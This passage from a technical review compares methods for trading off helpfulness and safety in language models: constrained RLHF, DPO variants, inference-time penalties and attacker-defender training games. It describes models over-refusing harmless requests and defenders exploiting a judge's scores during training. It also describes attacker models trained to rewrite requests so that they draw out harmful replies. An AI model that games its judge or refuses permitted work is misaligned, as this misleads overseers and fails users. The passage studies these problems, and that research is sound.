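Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small open model. They ran the whole procedure three times, collecting new labels each round, and from the second round they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke the latest model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's.

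Helpfulness also improved. In paired comparisons, human judges put the final model 364 Elo points ahead of Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 ahead for harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89 and 80 per cent. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 and 268 points respectively.

These gains are large, but the starting model left a lot of room for them. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) also identified a weakness in the helpfulness result. Safe RLHF's evaluation used the same provocative prompts to measure helpfulness and safety, and on such prompts a judge tends to rate a safe reply as helpful too. This test therefore provides little evidence about whether the model over-refuses ordinary requests.

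Dai and colleagues also compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety. GPT-4 judged even the models trained at weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than the Safe RLHF model. This is surprising, because the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ implies that training throughout with the right fixed multiplier should give the same result. Perhaps none of the seven weights was close enough, or perhaps changing the weight makes the training itself work better. The comparison shows that choosing the weight by hand is hard, but not that a constraint has a better optimum than a well-chosen weight.

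### Four ways to avoid the joint update

Updating the model and the multiplier together is fragile because the multiplier is adjusted using a noisy estimate of the model's average cost, and each adjustment changes the objective the model is trained on. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods need not converge even though the underlying problem is convex. Four later methods avoid the joint update, and each relies on the formula for $\pi_\lambda$.

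They also borrow from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a replacement for reinforcement learning. DPO solves the formula for the reward, with the multiplier at zero:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt no longer contains $Z(x)$, which is infeasible to compute because it sums over all possible replies. DPO puts this difference into the standard formula for human preferences and fits the model directly to pairs of replies. Training becomes an ordinary classification problem in which the model learns to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other.

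**Constrained DPO** keeps the changing multiplier but replaces the reinforcement learning. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, fix a multiplier, score every reply in the dataset by $r-\lambda c$, and generate new preferences from those scores. They then run DPO, measure the average cost of the resulting model, and adjust the multiplier before starting again. Their results, with a cost limit of zero, were:

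| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, multiplier 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, multiplier 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Safe RLHF went far below the limit and lost a lot of reward, which is what a badly timed multiplier would produce. The comparison isn't quite fair, because constrained DPO started from the newer Llama 2. A limit on the average can also be weak. In the last row, the individual costs had a spread of 16.70 around the average of $-0.58$, so many replies must have been on the harmful side of zero.

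**Stepwise alignment**, or SACPO, splits training into two steps. Because $e^{a+b}=e^a e^b$, the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ separates into a factor for helpfulness and a factor for safety. Wachi and colleagues therefore train the model for helpfulness first and then for safety, using the helpful model as the new reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as the new penalty weight. In theory, this produces the same model as training for both at once, and the order of the steps does not matter. A developer can use a different algorithm or dataset for each step, or start from a model that someone else has already made helpful.

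The experiments used the same starting model as Safe RLHF and tested helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 provocative ones. GPT-4 judged SACPO better than Safe RLHF on both. The order of the steps usually made little difference, but it mattered noticeably at one setting, which Wachi and colleagues suspect was due to imperfect optimisation. They still had to choose $\lambda$ by trying several values. They also averaged the weights of the helpful model and a deliberately over-cautious one, which let them adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety without further training.

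**One-shot dualisation** finds the multiplier before training begins. Huang and colleagues show that the best value the model can achieve at a given price has a closed form, which in the notation used here is

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-T)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The right multiplier minimises $D$. The slope of $D$ at any $\lambda$ is $T-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$, the amount by which the policy's average $c$ falls below the limit $T$. Liu and colleagues trained a model to estimate this quantity at each step. Huang and colleagues calculate it by reweighting replies from the reference model, as in the table for the four-reply example, so the search needs only a file of scores. The search is easy because $D$ is convex and has a single variable. One ordinary training run on $r-\lambda c$, using the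 $\lambda$ found by the search, then produces the final model.

Huang and colleagues scored 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, solved for the multiplier at eight safety targets, and trained a model for each. The measured safety gains closely matched the predictions. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the models, theirs were safer than those trained with DPO or Safe RLHF at any given level of helpfulness. The multiplier stabilised with about 600 prompts, but with fewer than 100 replies per prompt it came out too high, especially for strict targets, probably because a small sample contains few of the very safe replies that a strict target needs.

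This result also bears on the earlier puzzle about fixed weights. A single fixed multiplier, chosen well, did better than the moving one.

**SafeDPO** (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes the multiplier. It returns to the strict requirement that Dai and colleagues gave up, and treats the reward of any unsafe reply as minus infinity. The formula then gives every unsafe reply a probability of zero. Training towards that policy only requires editing the preference data. SafeDPO keeps a pair unchanged if the preferred reply is safe, swaps the two replies if only the other one is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. The optimum of ordinary DPO on the edited data is the solution to the strict problem, provided the reference model gives safe replies at least some minimum probability on every prompt.

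They add one setting, a margin that requires a wider gap between safe and unsafe replies, and prove that it leaves the optimum unchanged. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic that does not come from the objective. Both are right. The gap is infinite at the optimum, so a finite margin changes nothing there, but real training stops long before the optimum, and the margin affects where it stops.

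Kim and colleagues report on their conference poster that SafeDPO achieves nearly 100 per cent safety, "at the cost of conservativeness". The method in effect builds a threshold rule into the model's weights. It excludes responses labelled unsafe and prefers the more helpful of the rest, so it shares the main weakness of binary safety labels.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit on average cost but replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

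$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-T,\ 0\big).$$

This is better than an ordinary fixed price in one important way. In the four-reply example, a price of 5 pushed average risk down to 0.06 and refusals up to 26 per cent. The penalty here disappears once the average is within the limit, so setting it too high causes no extra caution. If $\lambda$ is above the correct multiplier $\lambda^*$, the best policy is simply the solution of the original constrained problem. To see this, write $R(\pi)$ for helpfulness minus the penalty for leaving the reference model, $J(\pi)$ for the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, and $\pi^*$ for the constrained solution. Then for every policy

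$$R(\pi)-\lambda\max(J(\pi),0)\ \le\ R(\pi)-\lambda^* J(\pi)\ \le\ R(\pi^*).$$

The developer needs only a number larger than $\lambda^*$, not its exact value. Wachi and colleagues derive an upper bound from any cautious policy that beats the safety limit by an amount $\xi$, such as one that refuses everything doubtful. The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is at most the helpfulness lost by switching to that policy, divided by $\xi$.

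Pandit and colleagues prove a looser guarantee: if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. The constant appears to be too small. Because rewards can range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, a policy can gain up to $2R_{\max}$ by breaking the limit, so the penalty has to be twice as large. Even with this easy correction, "certifiable" overstates the result, because the guarantee covers the average score from a learned cost model, at an exact optimum that training may not reach. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate penalty by testing several values.

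Their other change is to replace Safe RLHF's cost model with a plain classifier trained on 2,500 labelled replies. A set of $k$ replies has $k$ safety labels but $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels in Safe RLHF's training loss. They show that with only five replies, a harmless reply can get a positive cost because it is slightly worse than other harmless ones. In one of their examples, a novelist asks about picking a lock, and Safe RLHF's cost model marks the reply unsafe even though it says to call a locksmith or wait.

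The evidence for the new classifier is harder to assess. It passed 898 of 1,000 replies from its developers' own model as safe, and human experts agreed with 94 per cent of those judgments. Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 230, with the same rate of agreement. The older cost model was right 32 times when it judged Safe RLHF's replies to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. So many errors seem more likely to come from a misplaced cut-off than from sensitivity to keywords. Dai and colleagues measured about 86 per cent accuracy for their later cost models, and found that using a safety classifier's scores as the cost worked much worse than their combined loss.

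The headline result on jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, has a similar problem. Of 120 such prompts, 14 drew unsafe replies from the new model and 98 from Safe RLHF, but the cost model used to train the new model also judged the replies. Human judges saw a much smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half, they preferred the new model to Safe RLHF 54 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness. Against SACPO the figures were 60 and 52 per cent. The new model also differs from Safe RLHF in both its penalty and its cost model, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

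The paper rightly counts one of its showcase replies as safe, but the reply is also false. When asked how to launder money through a business, the new model answered that this is not possible because it is illegal.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5, which Yuan and colleagues described in August 2025, is the clearest example of this approach in a widely used product. The earlier o3 was trained to answer or refuse based on the request, so its response to the pyrotechnics question depended on the wording. Safe-completion training evaluates the reply instead, and rewards the most helpful one that stays within OpenAI's content policy.

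The reward is the product $h\cdot s$ of the helpfulness and safety scores, which implicitly puts a multiplier of $h/s$ on safety. For small changes, this is how many units of helpfulness the model can give up per unit of safety gained while the reward stays the same. The multiplier is 0.89 for a reply with $h=0.8$ and $s=0.9$, and it rises to 4 if the safety score falls to 0.2. The reward therefore pushes hardest towards safety when a reply is useful but dangerous, and much less when it is already safe. It also encourages partial answers, because one with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ scores higher than either a bare refusal or a full answer that breaks the policy.

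Unlike a budget, the product has the drawback of giving a reply with $h=1$ and $s=0.5$ the same reward as one with $h=0.5$ and $s=1$. If $s$ is the chance that a reply complies with the policy, a harmful reply gets zero reward rather than a negative one. That may be acceptable for a question about cleaning products, but it would not be for help with a biological weapon, where a developer would need a much steeper penalty or a separate filter.

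Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 and also ran a controlled experiment that varied the safety training. The experiment is the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training. In both comparisons, safe-completion training made replies safer, especially on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the models substantially more helpful. These are OpenAI's evaluations of its own policy. Uppaal and colleagues later found that general discussion of a risky topic is often unsafe, which gives some reason for caution, because a model may offer such discussion when it holds back the details.

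### What a trained model cannot change

A model's developer chooses a single balance between helpfulness and risk in advance, but a hospital and a homework service might reasonably want different balances. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* and offer a partial remedy. They use DPO to train four models, one each to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. Subtracting the unhelpful model's weights from the helpful model's gives a direction for helpfulness, and the other two models give a direction for harmlessness in the same way. An operator can then add more or less of each direction to a base model in seconds.

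On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined model was more helpful than Safe RLHF (2.00 against 1.58) but less safe (3.25 against 5.44 for harmlessness). On Mistral 7B it scored higher on both measures, as Safe RLHF's helpfulness score fell to $-3.69$. Safe RLHF produced a nearly useless model when the base model changed, which supports the complaint that the joint update is unstable. Adjustable weights also have a drawback, because each setting is in effect a new model that someone has to test before trusting it.

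Changing what counts as harmful takes more work than making the safety limit stricter. For a stricter limit, one-shot dualisation can reuse the old scores to find a new multiplier, but the developer still has to train the model again. If the definition of harm changes, the developer must first update the labels and the cost model. By contrast, a developer can change a guard model's threshold in an afternoon. This is why Chittepu and colleagues apply the multiplier to a frozen model's replies instead.

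The hardest objection to answer is that training builds the cost model's mistakes into the weights. In Dai and colleagues' final evaluation, the cost model ranked pairs correctly only 70 per cent of the time. Wachi and colleagues derive bounds on the resulting loss of helpfulness and safety that grow exponentially with the size of the scoring error divided by $\beta$. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 that they used in most experiments, an error of 0.1 multiplies the relevant term by $e^2$, or about 7. Worst-case bounds are often pessimistic, but it is clear enough that a scoring error can do more harm when training has more freedom to leave the reference model. The labels matter as much as the scoring errors. Pandit and colleagues told their labellers to mark as unsafe any reply that could help a malicious user, whatever the actual user wanted, and a model trained on such labels will over-refuse however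 good the optimiser is.

In their main experiments, Liu, Wachi, Huang, Kim and their colleagues also compare their models with other trained models, but not with the starting model plus a well-set threshold on its replies. That missing comparison would matter most here. Without it, they show that some ways of training are better than others, but not that training is better than a filter. Two of the groups that developed these methods, Dai and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues, say that checks before and after the model's reply should accompany the training.

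## The case for one calibrated penalty at inference time

Safe RLHF adjusts a model and a multiplier together, whereas Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), sets only the multiplier, $\lambda$. A frozen model writes several replies to each request, and the system returns the one with the highest value of $r-\lambda c$. The developer works out $\lambda$ once, from a small sample of prompts, and uses it for every later request.

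A developer who changes the safety limit only has to recalculate one number, which takes minutes once the sample replies have scores. The time saved depends on the alternative. Kim and colleagues needed about nine hours for the reinforcement learning in Safe RLHF, but only 23 minutes to train with SafeDPO. LARA also adds computation whenever the model is used, since in the main experiments it wrote and scored 20 replies for every one it sent.

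### One price for every prompt

A limit on average risk is a budget that all prompts share. Suppose a system gives up 5 units of helpfulness per unit of risk on medical questions but only 1 on chemistry questions, and the two kinds are equally common. Allowing 0.01 more risk on the medical questions would gain about 0.05 of helpfulness, and taking 0.01 off the chemistry questions would lose about 0.01. Average risk would stay the same and average helpfulness would rise. Swaps like this stop paying only when the price is the same everywhere, which is the argument for a single multiplier. (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's linear program implies a separate price for each prompt.)

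For the four replies in the running example, the penalised score $M-\lambda\Delta$ is:

| Multiplier | Refusal | Cautious answer | Full answer with safeguards | Unrestricted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −2.00 |

The system gives the unrestricted answer while the multiplier is below about 0.67, the full answer with safeguards from there up to 3, and the cautious answer from 3 to 8. The last two tie at 3, and above 8 the system refuses. When the only choices are one answer and a refusal, this method is the same as the ratio rule, and the proof of that rule works for any number of candidates.

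The risk of the chosen reply jumps from 0.15 to 0.05 as the multiplier passes 3, so it never equals the budget of 0.10. It doesn't have to, because the budget applies across all prompts together. If the right multiplier for the whole set were 2, the system would send the full answer with safeguards here and exceed 0.10, and safer replies to other prompts would offset the excess.

### How the calibration works

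LARA starts from the same problem as constrained training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]\le T.$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At a fixed price $\lambda$, the best policy is again the reweighted reference model $\pi_\lambda$, with its normalising constant $Z_\lambda$. The proof uses the fact that any distribution $q$ over replies to a prompt satisfies

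$$\mathbb{E}_q[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z_\lambda-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The method maximises the left side. On the right, only the last term depends on $q$. It contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The maximum is therefore at $q=\pi_\lambda$, where the value is $\beta\log Z_\lambda$. Averaging this value over prompts and adding $\lambda T$ gives the dual function $D(\lambda)$ that Huang and colleagues minimise before their single training run. Chittepu and colleagues contribute a way to use the multiplier without the training run.

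At the lowest point of $D$, average cost under $\pi_\lambda$ equals the limit. Average cost also falls steadily as the price rises:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}(c)\right]\le 0.$$

A higher multiplier moves probability from riskier replies to safer ones for the same prompt, and the variance in risk measures how much room there is for that shift. In the four-reply example with $\beta=0.2$, average risk falls at a rate of 0.23 per unit of multiplier when the multiplier is 1. When the multiplier is 5, the rate is 0.013, because almost all the probability is already on low-risk replies.

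Average cost never rises as the multiplier increases, so binary search can find the multiplier. The program tries the midpoint of an interval and keeps the upper half if average cost there is above the limit, or the lower half if it isn't. Twenty steps shrink an interval of length 10 to about 0.00001.

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. They resampled the prompts 10,000 times, recalculated the multiplier each time and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. This took about two minutes. They chose this cautious value in case later prompts differ from the calibration prompts. But resampling the same 2,000 prompts measures only sampling error, so it offers little protection against a new population of users.

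They also prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and of replies per prompt grow. The constants in the bound are too large to be useful in practice. Even if rewards, costs and the multiplier are all at most 1 in size and $\beta$ is 1, the theorem's conditions require more than nine million replies per prompt. Evidence that 20 replies are enough must come from experiments, and Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 100 gave multipliers that were too high.

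### Whole replies and single tokens

The theory fits best-of-N fairly well, because best-of-N draws whole replies from the reference model and ranks them by the same quantity, $r-\lambda c$. Chittepu and colleagues therefore describe the multiplier as exact for methods that choose among whole replies. It is exact for the reweighted model $\pi_\lambda$, but best-of-N does not sample from $\pi_\lambda$, and always taking the top candidate does not in general converge to it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a version that picks one of the N candidates with probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature. With $\beta$ as the temperature, this version converges to $\pi_\lambda$, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

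In the four-reply example, the reweighted model meets the budget of 0.10 at a multiplier of about 2.5. A system that picks the highest-scoring reply at that multiplier always sends the full answer with safeguards, at a risk of 0.15.

With 20 replies per prompt, LARA's calibration formula estimates the average cost of the random version of best-of-20. The developer could remove the mismatch simply by searching for the multiplier at which the top-scoring replies themselves meet the limit on average. Apart from ties, no other way of choosing among the same candidates would then be more helpful within that limit.

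Other decoders apply the scores while the model is still writing, and for them Chittepu and colleagues call the multiplier a heuristic. To reproduce $\pi_\lambda$ one token at a time, a decoder would need

$$\pi_\lambda(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where the average runs over every way the reference model might finish the reply after token $y_t$. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a real model, so decoders replace it with a score for the unfinished text.

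ARGS, one such decoder, uses a reward model trained only on finished replies. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give unfinished text any score. For example, if it scored every unfinished reply as zero and put the whole reward on the last token, the decoder would write exactly what the reference model would have written until that token. Their own decoder, PARGS, uses a reward model trained on unfinished replies and assumes that the opening of a better reply is itself better. This avoids arbitrary scores, but the result still does not match any single policy over whole replies. CD-Q is trained to predict the average final score from the text so far, which is closer to what the formula needs. It is still an approximation, because the formula averages exponentials of the score, and the average of an exponential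 is generally larger than the exponential of the average.

### Calibration tests on small models

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two small open models that they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. For Llama, they varied the cost limit and measured the replies that best-of-20 selected:

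| Cost limit | Calibrated multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

Average cost stayed within every achievable limit. The main experiments used a limit of −4, and the paper places the calibrated multiplier right at the boundary between breaking and keeping it. The table suggests that the multiplier was somewhat higher than necessary. A multiplier of 0.27 gave an average cost of −3.89 and one of 0.61 gave −4.13, so the value that just reaches −4 lies between them. The 97.5th percentile probably explains part of the gap between that value and the calibrated one, and the difference between the random and top-scoring versions of best-of-N may explain the rest.

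The last rows show that selection can do little when the candidates are poor. Compared with no penalty, a multiplier of 0.61 reduced the cost about 60 per cent as much as a multiplier of 17 did, and no multiplier could bring the cost down to −5. Only more candidates or a different model could have made the replies safer than the penalty could make them.

The cost limits are hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the Llama model started with a lower cost. They trained the cost model only on comparisons, so a cost of zero has no special meaning, unlike in Safe RLHF. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a fixed improvement over the reference model.

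### Comparison with trained models

The main comparison used 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts for Llama and only 256 for Qwen. Public reward and cost models from the PKU-Alignment team scored the replies. On Llama, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-20 with the calibrated multiplier of 0.6 was the best inference-time method. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Without a penalty, best-of-20 selected very harmful replies, and raising the multiplier to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety. The token-level decoders were safer but less helpful than the fine-tuned starting model, and CD-Q was the safest of them.

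The gap Chittepu and colleagues found between selection and training depends on how well they trained the competing models. Kim and colleagues scored their own models with the same public judges and got the opposite order. Over three training runs, SafeDPO averaged a reward of 1.04 and a cost of −6.2, against 0.39 and −2.7 for Safe RLHF. Each team's ranking may reflect its starting model and settings as much as the methods.

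### A judge that hardly reacted

Chittepu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the Llama replies from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Safe RLHF again came first, and best-of-20 did about as well as SafeDPO. But the calibrated penalty had almost no effect by these ratings, since the scores for best-of-20 barely changed whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 or 2.0.

They attribute the flat ratings to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as one overall quality. Across all methods and multipliers, its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public reward and cost models. If the judge merges the two qualities, a gain in safety and a loss of helpfulness could cancel out. They conclude that the flat ratings are consistent with LARA working, and recommend relying on the public models instead.

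Kim and colleagues' results support part of this. They found that GPT-4 often rated harmful answers as unhelpful even when they answered the question directly. It gave their fine-tuned starting model 4.25 for helpfulness, against 7.68 for Safe RLHF and 8.14 for SafeDPO. But human raters, whom the team had told to count a direct answer to a harmful question as helpful, marked 87 per cent of the starting model's replies as helpful, against about 50 per cent for each of the other two models.

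But if a judge marks harmful answers down on both scales, safer replies should raise both ratings. The ratings stay flat only if a loss of quality offsets the gain at both 0.6 and 2.0. GPT-4o-mini could also detect the penalty's effect in the same experiment, since its harmlessness ratings rose with the multiplier for all three token-level decoders. A simpler explanation is that the replies best-of-20 selected at different multipliers were too similar to change a 10-point rating.

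The public models are also less independent than the paper's term for them, "gold", suggests. The model card for the cost judge, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, lists PKU-SafeRLHF as its training data, and Ji, Hong and colleagues, in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe that dataset as a sibling of BeaverTails, which was used to train LARA's own scorers. Kim and colleagues showed how much a closer overlap can distort results. When the judges were nearly the same as the models used to train Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. With the public judges that Chittepu and colleagues used, they scored 4.2 and 4.6 respectively. LARA's overlap is looser, but these judges may still rate its selected replies higher than people would. The flat ratings are therefore some evidence that the real benefit is smaller than the main results suggest, and Chittepu and colleagues report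 no human ratings that could confirm or refute this.

### Other limits at inference time

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which maximises helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a floor. The argument for a floor is that extra safety stops being useful beyond some point. In a test of a 7-billion-parameter model, replies received harmlessness scores on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 rated over 90 per cent of those scoring at least −12 as harmless.

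SITAlign estimates a new multiplier at every token. A full search each time would be too slow, so SITAlign uses one quadratic approximation around zero. In the four-reply example, with $\beta=0.2$, a single such step gives a multiplier of 2.1 instead of 2.5, and an average risk of 0.114 instead of 0.10. LARA searches only once, so it can use an accurate search.

On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, SITAlign beat a decoder that maximises a weighted sum of the two scores by 22.3 per cent on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 scored a reply at least as high as the baseline's. But the weighted-sum decoder's replies were less harmful, and a different weight might have given the same balance as SITAlign. The result shows that a floor is a convenient way to choose a balance, but not that it produces better replies than a well-chosen weight.

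Pandit and colleagues object that a fixed multiplier doesn't ensure that each reply is safe, so their version of best-of-N penalises only cost above the limit. With a large enough penalty, it rejects every candidate over the limit whenever at least one is within it. They report over 90 per cent safe replies with ten candidates, against 60 per cent for Safe RLHF. However, their candidates can come from a model they had already trained for safety, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

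Chittepu and colleagues did not test a threshold rule either, which would discard every reply above a fixed cost score and send the most helpful one left. They compared the calibrated multiplier only with no penalty, a larger penalty and several trained models. Testing the rule would have taken little extra computation, because all 20 candidates already had helpfulness and cost scores. LARA has no fallback reply, so it sends one of its candidates even when all 20 are dangerous, whereas a threshold rule would refuse.

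## The case for modelling a second player

LARA and conformal risk control both rely on later prompts resembling the calibration sample. People who want harmful help have an incentive to break that assumption, because they can reword a refused request and try again. A system that met its risk budget last month may therefore exceed it next month without having changed. Game theory accounts for this reaction by modelling these people as a second player with their own goals and choices.

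Researchers use games here in two ways. Some train a second language model as an opponent, which writes prompts and learns which ones succeed. This opponent can find dangerous prompts that nobody had collected. Others use an opponent that exists only in the mathematics, like the one that set the multiplier $\lambda$ in the constrained problem. It cannot find new prompts, but its game is usually small enough to solve.

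### How AdvGame trains an attacker and a defender

*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) trained an adversarial model to write varied prompts that expose weaknesses, and a defensive model to respond to those prompts. It focused on safety and left helpfulness to future work. AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, includes both.

Each round of AdvGame starts from a plain request labelled harmful or harmless. The attacker writes two new versions, and any version that changes the request's meaning loses automatically. The defender sees only the rewritten text and writes two replies to each version. A judge model then picks the more direct reply if the original request was harmless, or the better deflection if it was harmful. A good deflection engages with the subject but offers only safe, related information, and a flat refusal scores poorly as one. The attacker and defender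 both train on the judge's preferences with a form of DPO, the attacker on pairs of prompts and the defender on pairs of replies.

A defender that faced only harmful requests could refuse everything and never lose. AdvGame also includes harmless requests, and the attacker earns a reward for making one look so suspicious that the defender deflects it. A defender that refuses too readily therefore loses those rounds.

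### Zero-sum and non-zero-sum rewards

The obvious reward for the attacker is the negative of the defender's, which makes the game zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. Suppose the judge scores three possible replies to a harmful request as follows (the figures are hypothetical):

| Reply | Deflection score | Compliance score | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
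|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe redirection | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker gets as much reward for confusing the defender into writing gibberish as for extracting a harmful answer. The attacker can therefore rely on confusion, which gives the defender little practice against real attempts. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish earns no reward in either case, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

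Dropping the zero-sum assumption weakens a theoretical guarantee, which is that a player's equilibrium strategy secures a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. In other games, an equilibrium strategy is generally only the best response to one particular opponent, and a real attacker with different goals might do more damage.

Paulus and colleagues also distrust judges that score one reply at a time. Their judge compares both replies, and only its ranking of them matters. When they scored replies separately on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the defender became less safe and less useful. Its rate of harmful replies on one test rose from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent, even though the rewards recorded during training looked better. They take this as a sign that the models had learned to exploit the judge.

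### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, is zero-sum apart from some rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the original request's intent. A guard model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender receives a reward for a harmless reply, and another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. Each role reasons before it writes, and the other role receives only the final text.

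The gibberish objection has less force against these rewards. A nonsense reply to a harmless request is neither harmful nor a refusal, so the defender gets the full reward and the attacker gains nothing. But the game has a different weakness, because it does not reward good answers. Self-play alone cut Qwen2.5-14B's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model follows instructions, from 36.9 to 21.0. Liu and colleagues raised it to 38.1 by also training the model on its own earlier answers to harmless prompts. With this extra training, the model lost some of the safety gain, and its rate of harmful replies to disguised requests rose from 27 to 37 per cent.

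Sharing one set of weights keeps the method's compute low. Each experiment took roughly two to four hours on four GPUs, while AdvGame used 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours. The objection to sharing is that the same weights must learn both to attack and to resist attack. Paulus and colleagues add that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore unsafe to deploy as a defender.

### MAGIC and the penalty for blanket refusal

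In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) return to two separate models and update them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. They found that an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to play the attacker, so they first trained their attacker on worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request.

MAGIC's defender gets one reward for harmlessness and another for refusing correctly:

$$R_{\text{def}}=\pm\, r_{\text{harm}}\ \pm\, r_{\text{ref}}.$$

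The first term is positive if the reply is safe and negative if it is harmful. The second term is positive if the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and negative otherwise. A defender that refuses everything therefore loses $r_{\text{ref}}$ on every harmless request, and half of the training requests are harmless. Self-RedTeam's refusal reward has almost the same form.

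Both versions treat refusal as the right response to any harmful request. A harmless, informative reply to such a request earns less than a refusal unless the guard model classifies it as a refusal. This is nearly the opposite of AdvGame's preference for deflection, and of OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards partial answers.

### Safety and over-refusal results

All three groups tested their models on WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests written to resemble attacks, and on the harmless questions in XSTest. These are the results before and after training, in per cent:

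| Method and model | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
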